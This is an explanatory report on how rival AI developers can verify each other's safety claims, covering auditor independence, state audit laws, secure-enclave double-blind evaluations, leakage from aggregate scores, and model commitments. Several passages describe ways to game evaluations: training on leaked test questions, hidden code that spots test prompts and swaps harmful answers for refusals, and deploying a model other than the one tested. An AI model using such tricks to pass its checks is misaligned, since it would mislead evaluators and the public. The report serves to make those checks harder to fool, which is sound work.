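Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement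 did not depend on finding more honest firms.

In the payoff example at the start, a check changed a developer's decision only if a careful rival was at least twice as likely to pass as a racing one. Under Gujarat's old system, 93% of plants passed on particles, though only 41% complied. Even if every compliant plant passed, violators made up the other 52 points, so at least 88% of violators passed (52 ÷ 59). Compliant plants were therefore at most 1.13 times as likely to pass as violators, so a pass gave almost no information. If the 80% reduction applied equally to these violators, about 18% of them would pass under the new system. Assuming compliant plants always passed, they would then be between five and six times as likely to pass as violators.

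### How far the trial carries over

The researchers introduced most of their changes together, so the trial can't show how well any one of them would work alone. Gujarat also had conditions that AI audits lack, including hundreds of plants, many auditors, and a regulator that could require a plant to accept whichever auditor it was randomly assigned. If only three or four organisations can test whether a model schemes, a developer can prepare for all of them, and in most places it can refuse to let one in. Central payment would also help less in AI, because several leading evaluators already work without a fee but depend on developers for access.

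Repeat measurement carries over best to AI audits, at least for some claims. A second auditor can rerun a test on a frozen version of a model, much as a technician can take another reading at a chimney. But to check whether managers decided in a meeting to ignore a warning, a second auditor can only reread the same records and interview the same people, whose accounts may have changed.

### Accenture and METR

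Anthropic announced in mid-September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would be its first embedded assessor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced the previous December. NPR reported that this group promotes Anthropic's tools to companies, and that the press releases about the new role did not address the possible conflict.

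A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Arthur Andersen's consulting fees drew a similar objection, because an auditor that earns more from a client's other business than from the audit stands to lose more than its audit fee if it reports an unwelcome finding. Accenture is large, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing its main client. But the people who run the joint business group still have a reason to want good relations with Anthropic, and a rival can't tell from outside how much influence they have on the assessors. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting were unsettled, and said it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

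METR, which takes no fees from developers, assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Working without payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs good relations with developers. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

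Ties between auditors and the developers they assess are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A rival that insisted on an auditor with no connections might get one who did not understand the models. It can reasonably ask instead that connections be disclosed and that people with close personal ties be kept away from the decisive findings.

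### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

An auditor also depends on the developer's staff, who know where the relevant records are and which questions to ask. In October 2026, a public dispute began over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The employees believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason for her firing was her access to an executive's email. She said she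 had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes these statements and the company's reply.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It called the matter a "breach of trust" but gave no further details, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment.

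The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons it can't lawfully or fairly publish, and employees may not know everything an investigation found. But the effect on an audit may be similar either way. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe, and will probably say less. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the former employees asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Mowshowitz, who quotes that request in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers the clarity of those rules a key early test. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

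A rival should ask for a written rule, agreed before the audit, that lists what employees may tell the auditor without asking permission. The auditor should also report whether the developer dismissed or reassigned any of the auditor's contacts during the audit, even if the auditor can't say why.

### Ways to make an auditor less dependent

*Pooled funding* would end direct payment from developer to auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That came to roughly $10–50 million per company on the 2025 figures they used. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give all assessors a protected way to report interference. Two rivals could do the same on a small scale by each putting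 half the fee in escrow before either knows who the auditor will be. But a fund can't give an auditor access to a developer's computers, and if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the findings can stop paying.

*Assignment by a public body* comes closest to the Gujarat system. The developer can't choose its auditor or, if the law requires audits, refuse one. The public body must be able to judge technical competence and resist political pressure. Brundage and colleagues propose a less intrusive "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could set standards and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, but a developer would still choose among the accredited ones.

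*Joint selection* needs no new institution. The two companies might agree on a list of seven qualified organisations, let each strike out two, and choose one of the rest at random. Each company can then exclude an auditor with ties to the other. The number of strikes should be small, or a company being audited could remove every auditor likely to find a problem. This method protects the public less well than it protects the companies from each other, because two developers who both want to pass may agree on a lenient auditor.

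*A second auditor* can repeat part of the first one's work, and no one has to give up the right to choose the first. Suppose the first auditor reports 50 findings, five of them wrong, and the second repeats ten chosen at random. The second has a 69% chance of picking at least one wrong finding. If only one finding is wrong, the chance falls to 20%, even though that finding may decide whether the claim holds. The second auditor should therefore repeat every decisive finding and a random sample of the others, drawn after the first auditor submits its report. The main drawback is that the prover's secrets will reach a second group of people. The two companies can limit that risk by having both auditors work on the prover's premises under the same confidentiality terms.

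Rivals could reproduce much of the Gujarat system without a regulator by combining joint selection, a fee held in escrow and a partial repeat of the audit. The prover would have to agree in advance to admit whichever auditor is drawn. The companies would also need legal advice, because competition law applies to the arrangement.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even an independent auditor may have seen too little to support a strong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

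| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system | The system had the reported properties, if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and looks at risks across the company | The conclusion covers more than one product and rests less on the company's word, but deception remains possible |
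| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Confidence is higher than at AAL-2, but the auditor still can't rule out significant deception |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to detect significant deception by the company | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that would materially change the result |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations would gain work if developers followed its advice. That is a reason to read its estimates of demand carefully, though these staff also know better than most how little access auditors have had.

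The audit level needed depends on the claim. If a prover has fixed the model version and the verifier wants to know how often a filter fails, an AAL-1 audit may be enough. A claim that a developer monitors every training run needs at least AAL-2, and a claim that it has no secret training run needs AAL-4, which is not yet feasible.

The levels measure the depth of an audit, not the auditor's independence, so an auditor with deep access could still have a large commercial interest in the prover. To protect independence, the paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A rival should ask for the assurance level and the financial disclosures.

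### What current rules require

American states have begun to regulate AI auditors, but most of the rules have not taken effect yet, and only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit.

| Rule | Must a developer have an audit? | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | State must publish criteria for auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
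| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 at the earliest |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No, a pilot programme | Signed in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions | Published in 2025 |
| White House accord | Signatories promise it voluntarily | Signed in September 2026 |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The state agency that awards the designation must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An auditor may accept market-rate payment from that company, but the payment can't depend on the result. Working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from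 competing AI companies, so rivals have a say in the standards. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) doesn't require any developer to hire a designated auditor. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

AB 1405, signed the same day, has stricter rules on independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets them out:

- An auditor may not work for a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
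- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access or evidence.
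- The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

An auditor that breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence and reporting rules. The law covers only audits of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a private check of a rival's claim may fall outside it. Two companies could still copy its rules into their contract, but they would have to decide for themselves whether a joint business group like Accenture's counts as a relationship that impairs independence, because the law doesn't list examples.

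Illinois requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law requires conflict-of-interest screening and publication of the report. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version of the bill filed in the Senate in May, barred the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barred payment that depended on the result. It also gave the auditor unredacted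 versions of the developer's published safety documents and gave the developer 30 days to publish a redacted report.

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, as the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explained before the bill passed. Certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability, according to AI Frontiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

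NPR reported that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, while Koivula and Tlaie wrote that the code of practice requires independent assessment in certain situations. These accounts probably differ because signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign accept its commitments, with the exceptions described earlier.

In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, so a rival has no legal means to enforce it or challenge a signatory's choice of auditor.

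The Illinois audit will probably be the most useful to rivals, because it will produce a public report on every large developer each year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which set out how developers manage catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so the audit may confirm only that a company kept modest promises. But a developer that wants to convince its rivals could write a specific claim into its framework, such as that it monitors every reinforcement learning run. From 2028, the law would then require an auditor to check that claim.

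## Running tests in hardware that neither side can read

An independent auditor has to see the prover's secrets before reporting on them, so every audit lets more people learn them. Secure hardware could remove the need for an auditor to see them in some tests. The prover loads its model and the verifier loads its questions into a machine that neither can read, and the machine outputs only the result they agreed to release.

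### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private, and *R* the information it requires from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when

*P*(M) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(M) ≠ ∅

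Each side needs something the other wants to hide. The verifier needs to run the prover's model, but the prover won't hand over the weights. The prover wants to know that the test is fair, but the verifier won't share the questions, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on outside testing has protected the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. Their example is ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set, because any question sent through a company's API reaches that company's computers.

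A developer can also train on test questions by accident, for instance if it stores customers' requests and later adds them to its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and a second study in which leaked questions inflated larger models' scores more than smaller models'. A developer can promise not to store the questions, but the verifier can't check that it kept the promise. Some test makers therefore withhold their questions. The data company Scale AI withheld its questions when it announced a 600-question test on chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy chief said that people can trust the results if models have never seen the questions.

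### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that runs code and holds data that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

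This protection is useless if the program inside the enclave sends the test questions to the prover. Both sides therefore need to know which program is running, and remote attestation tells them. It is a signed message from the hardware stating which code it is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and the chip signs the fingerprints. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the recipient:

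- The signature comes from a genuine chip.
- The fingerprint matches software that the recipient has approved.
- The message contains a random number that the recipient has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old message.

A fingerprint alone doesn't reveal what the software does. The two sides also need to read the source code, rebuild the program from it, and check that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the program in the enclave. They can't do this for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, which manufacturers keep secret.

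A test between two rivals could then run as follows:

1. The companies agree on the claim, the test program and the exact form of the result. Each can give the other a dummy model or dummy questions, so that both can write and debug their code without the real ones.
2. One of them, or a third party, starts the enclave.
3. Each company asks for an attestation and makes the three checks.
4. The prover encrypts its model and the verifier encrypts its questions, using keys that only the attested enclave can unlock.
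5. Both companies approve the run, and the program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
6. The enclave releases the agreed result, deletes everything else and shuts down.

According to Trask and colleagues, the host's one privilege is being able to switch the enclave off. A host that saw the result first could abort the run and blame a technical fault. The program should therefore send the result to both companies at the same time, and their record of runs should include every start of the enclave.

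### Code that is itself a secret

The method is simplest when both sides can read the whole program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires could read a short program together, check that the enclave is running it, enter their balances and learn only who has more.

AI tests are harder because the code may also be confidential. A developer's software for running its model can reveal the model's design, and the verifier's grading software can reveal what the verifier is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would contain basic mathematical operations from public software libraries and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. A program would check the hidden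 parts against the list. The verifier wouldn't know exactly what the hidden code computes, but it would know that the code can't leak the verifier's questions.

This hardware protects secrets better than it prevents cheating. Hidden code that can't send anything out could still detect a test question and replace a harmful answer with a refusal, using only permitted operations. The verifier should therefore insist on reading any code that filters or changes the model's answers.

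### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built and measured a working prototype at the University of Cambridge. Their protocol has three steps:

- *Preparation.* The developer can load its full model into an enclave, which compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the fingerprints of the full and compressed models.
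- *Audit.* The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases one overall result. An attestation ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, and goes into a public log.
- *Use.* A customer sends requests to a model in an enclave and receives evidence with each answer that the audited model produced it. This step deals with the separate problem of showing that the tested model is the one in use.

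The design is meant to withstand attackers who control the network, the operating software or the machine itself, but not those who shut the service down. It assumes the maker of the secure hardware is honest, which in the prototype was Amazon, also the cloud operator. It also assumes the auditor has agreed on the test with a regulator, so that the developer can accept questions it never sees. Two rivals have no such regulator, so the one being tested would need a trusted third party to confirm that the questions match the claim.

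The prototype ran on ordinary processors because the version of Amazon's enclaves the researchers used did not support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversation. They compared the model in the enclave with the same model on an ordinary processor outside it and with an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

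| | Enclave, four cores | No enclave, four cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own figures this is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

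The filter test described earlier uses 3,000 requests. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the model has to generate 900,000 tokens. That would take 74 minutes on the GPU and nearly six days in the enclave, at a cost of about $52. Two AI companies could easily afford this for a small model. A model a hundred times larger would be too slow and would not fit in the enclave's memory.

Compression causes a subtler problem, because the preparation step proves that the developer made the compressed model from the full one but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than the uncompressed copy, though the researchers attribute part of the gap to a different limit on text length. The two gave toxic answers about equally often, but 500 prompts are far too few to reveal a difference in failures that occur once in a thousand requests. A rival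 should treat the result as evidence about only the compressed model unless the companies have compared both versions on the behaviour in the claim.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, free software that lets organisations run agreed computations on data they don't show each other. In 2024 it tried PySyft with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The trial ran in Microsoft's cloud, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of the H100 enclave for AI evaluation across two organisations.

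The trial was very small. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public OpenAI model from 2019 whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset instead of its confidential tests. The participants did not try to hide the model's design.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation, and some felt they were shown too much technical detail. They asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

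OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial fell short of the central goal of protecting real secrets, because both sides used public material. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that did involve real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in the country.

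The trial used one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored, so the trial is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement, state that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report, which staff of Google, OpenMined, AVERI and other participants wrote together, is more guarded. It admits three gaps:

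- Gemini's software depends on Google's own confidential components. Replacing them with public ones was too much work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy, because the build process uses private signing keys.
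- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

Google was also the prover and owned the cloud, so the company with the most obvious reason to see the prompts ran the machines, vouched for the software and supplied the code that AVERI could not read. This doesn't suggest that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement probably does prevent employees from accidentally copying them into training data. But a rival that suspects deliberate cheating would have to trust Google at several points where the method is supposed to make trust unnecessary.

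PySyft may also help verify claims that can't be settled by testing a model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to show that an outsider could use PySyft to investigate a language model's non-public training dataset. NIST, the US standards agency, has agreed to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data.

### How an agreed result can leak

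Even if the hardware works perfectly, the result reveals some information about the model. Suppose the verifier puts ten questions to a model, and the enclave reports only the total number of harmful answers. If the verifier repeats the test with some of those questions removed, it can compare the two totals to learn about the model's answers to the removed questions.

| Run | Questions asked | Harmful answers | What the verifier can work out |
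|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 10 | 3 | Three of the ten answers were harmful |
| Second | 1 to 9 | 2 | The answer to question 10 was harmful |
| Third | 1 to 8 | 2 | The answer to question 9 was harmless |

If the model answers consistently, ten runs reveal the outcome of every question, although the prover agreed to disclose only totals. An unusual scoring rule can do the same in one run. Suppose a harmful answer to the first question counts for 1 point, to the second for 2, to the third for 4, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. A total of 37 then means that only the first, third and sixth answers were harmful (1 + 4 + 32). A verifier could misuse this by adding questions that have nothing to do with safety. For example, it might give an unreleased model ten hard chip design problems and learn which ones it can solve.

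The prover can learn about hidden questions in a similar way if it sees the score and can submit more than one version of its model. Suppose the first version gives 40 harmful answers to 100 hidden questions. The prover trains a second version to refuse everything about cyberattacks, changes nothing else, and the number of harmful answers falls to 31. It then knows that nine of the failed questions concerned cyberattacks. It can repeat this for other subjects to work out what the test covers, and train for it.

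The companies can prevent most of this by fixing the model version, the question set and the number of runs in advance, and by giving every question the same weight. Each run needs both sides' approval, so either can refuse to load its part again. The program should also withhold separate scores for small groups of questions, because the score for a group of one question is the answer to that question.

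Health agencies have dealt with the same problem. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a system that lets British and American organisations combine statistics without showing each other their raw numbers. An enclave adds up the totals from both sides, hides any result below five and adds a small random error to each figure. The size of the error depends on a number called epsilon (ε), which the designers set to 1. At that setting, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7.

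In the ten-question example, random error of this kind would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 for each total and 2 for the difference between two totals, so the verifier could learn very little from a difference of one. But if the verifier could repeat each run 100 times and average the results, the standard deviation of the difference would shrink to 0.2, and the verifier could again infer the outcome for question 10. Random error therefore hides individual outcomes only if the number of runs is limited.

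These methods don't suit every safety claim. In the filter test, the claim holds only if none of the 3,000 trials fails. A rule that hides results below five would make zero failures look the same as four, and random error could turn a pass into a failure. A single pass-or-fail answer suits such a claim better, since it leaves nothing to average.

Written answers reveal much more than scores. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. A prover might allow this for a research institute, but a rival could use the answers to train its own model. The two companies could let a trusted third party read the answers, though someone would then see the secrets again, or they could run a grading program inside the enclave. Automatic graders make mistakes, however, and OpenAI found its own grader's mistakes in the 2025 exercise by reading transcripts. If nobody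 may read the answers, the companies should first test the grader on answers from a public model and compare its verdicts with those of human experts.

### Whom the two sides still have to trust

A secure enclave changes whom the companies have to trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the machine's owner and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. The protection would also fail if the secret inside a chip leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates. Someone with those keys could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and both companies would then send their secrets to it.

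Manufacturers also make mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues cite enclave weaknesses that researchers published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. An attestation includes the version of the chip's firmware, so a careful verifier can reject versions with known faults, but it can't screen for faults that nobody has reported yet.

The companies could run the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers. If the results agree, they can be false only if both systems failed. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because a fault in either enclave could expose the model and the questions. The companies should choose based on which risk worries them more. A false result may be the greater danger for a small model that is already on sale, while theft of the weights is almost certainly the greater danger for an unreleased one.

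Physical access is a more serious weakness between rivals. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated attacks by someone who can handle the machine. It recommends enclosures that prevent such attacks or at least detect and record them. The prover's data centre is the most convenient place for a test because the model is already there, but testing there gives the prover unlimited time alone with the hardware that holds the verifier's questions.

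A data centre that belongs to neither company would be safer for both, but a neutral one may be hard to find because several of the largest cloud companies develop their own models or have invested in companies that do. The companies could instead put a machine in a locked room at an auditor's office, inspect it together before the test and seal it until the run is over.

Bicakci stresses that attestation is evidence of which model and software processed an input, not of whether the outcome was fair or correct. An enclave will run a test even if it is badly designed. It also can't show that the prover loaded the same model its customers use.

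### Confidential computing on AI chips today

Confidential computing, which means running work inside enclaves, reached AI chips only recently. The H100 was the first GPU to support it, and the feature was still in public testing during the 2024 trial. According to Bicakci, Microsoft now sells access to a language model that runs inside an enclave, with a public record of the approved model and software versions, and Anthropic has published a technical design for a similar service.

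Estimates of the overhead vary widely. For both of its trials, OpenMined cites a slowdown of less than 5% on the H100, but this figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and OpenMined reports no measurement of its own. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a finished system with GPUs might cost about five times as much as one without enclaves. The two figures may not conflict, because Nvidia's covers only the work on the chip, while a complete test also involves encrypting, moving and loading large files. Even the higher computing cost would not stop two large companies from checking a claim. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

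Size is a harder limit for the most capable models. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current systems are typically unsuitable for running or training these models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A model with eight billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on one H100. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight, which would require at least 13 H100s, before counting the memory needed to process requests.

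The companies would therefore have to spread a large model over many chips, with an enclave on each and encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next goal, using clusters of H100s and the newer B200. The report on the 2024 trial warns that this setup would create new ways for secrets to leak, since the timing of messages between the chips could reveal proprietary information about a model even if nobody can read them, and lists this as a problem for further research. For now, rivals can realistically use enclaves for smaller commercial models like the one Google tested, while claims about the largest models will still need an auditor who is allowed to see those models.

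## Proving which model was tested and which is running

An audit or a test in a secure enclave can show how one model behaved on one occasion, but the developer may then deploy a different one. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a case in which an auditor correctly certifies a model, and a dishonest provider then runs another one in its product without users being able to tell.

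A developer may also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, changing the hidden instructions, or letting the model reason for less time. Any of these could change how often the product answers a forbidden request.

To connect a test result to a product, the verifier needs a fixed record of the tested model and evidence that the same model produces the product's answers. A cryptographic commitment provides the record. The evidence can come from an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof, recomputation or, much less reliably, the answers themselves.

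### Fixing the model with a commitment

The developer computes a hash of its weights, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies the software in an enclave, and publishes it before the test. The hash is typically 256 bits long, however large the weights file is. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one, but nobody can recover the weights from the hash.

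The developer also can't prepare two models with the same value, one for the test and one for the product. To find such a pair, it would have to try about 2¹²⁸ files, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

A hash alone does not hide a secret that others could guess. If a developer published a hash of the number of training runs it started in March, a rival could hash every number up to 10,000 and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the secret before hashing, and discloses the random number only to whoever checks the commitment. Model weights are too long to guess from scratch, but a rival might suspect that a model is a copy of a public one, and the random number prevents the rival from checking by hashing the public weights.

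Developers can also commit to a large file in pieces. They hash each piece, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one value remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, a developer can reveal one piece out of a million and show that it belongs to the committed file by providing only 20 further hashes.

A commitment covers only what the developer includes in it. The same weights can behave differently with other filters or standing instructions, so the developer should commit to those too, along with the number format and the rule for choosing each word. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A commitment makes one such change easy to detect, because updating the model changes the value. But a published value doesn't show which model customers are using.

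### The warhead comparison

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a physical version designed for disarmament treaties. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the host country won't reveal how it builds warheads. The two sides first need one warhead that both accept as genuine, such as one the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. The protocol then checks whether the other object matches it.

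The host fires neutrons through each object at an array of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads every detector with a starting count. In an example with invented numbers, a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, which the host has loaded with 700, for a total of 1,000. The host loads the other detectors so that they also reach 1,000 behind a real warhead. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to that first detector, the total is 1,150, and the inspector knows that the objects differ.

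The host could try to cheat by loading a count of only 550 into the detectors behind the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector then randomly chooses which set goes behind which object. If the inspector swaps them, the count is 850 for the genuine warhead and 1,150 for the fake. A cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping it in ten. Real counts fluctuate, so the inspector would look for agreement within the expected noise.

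In proofs about AI models, the prover also has to commit itself before it knows which random check it will face, and it masks the secret values so that a correct response reveals nothing about them.

### Random checks on a model's arithmetic

A language model produces each word mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying tables *A* and *B* gives table *C*, and that each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the work takes about *n*³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

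*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, roughly 3,300 times fewer when *n* is 10,000. Proof systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime *p*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the check passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

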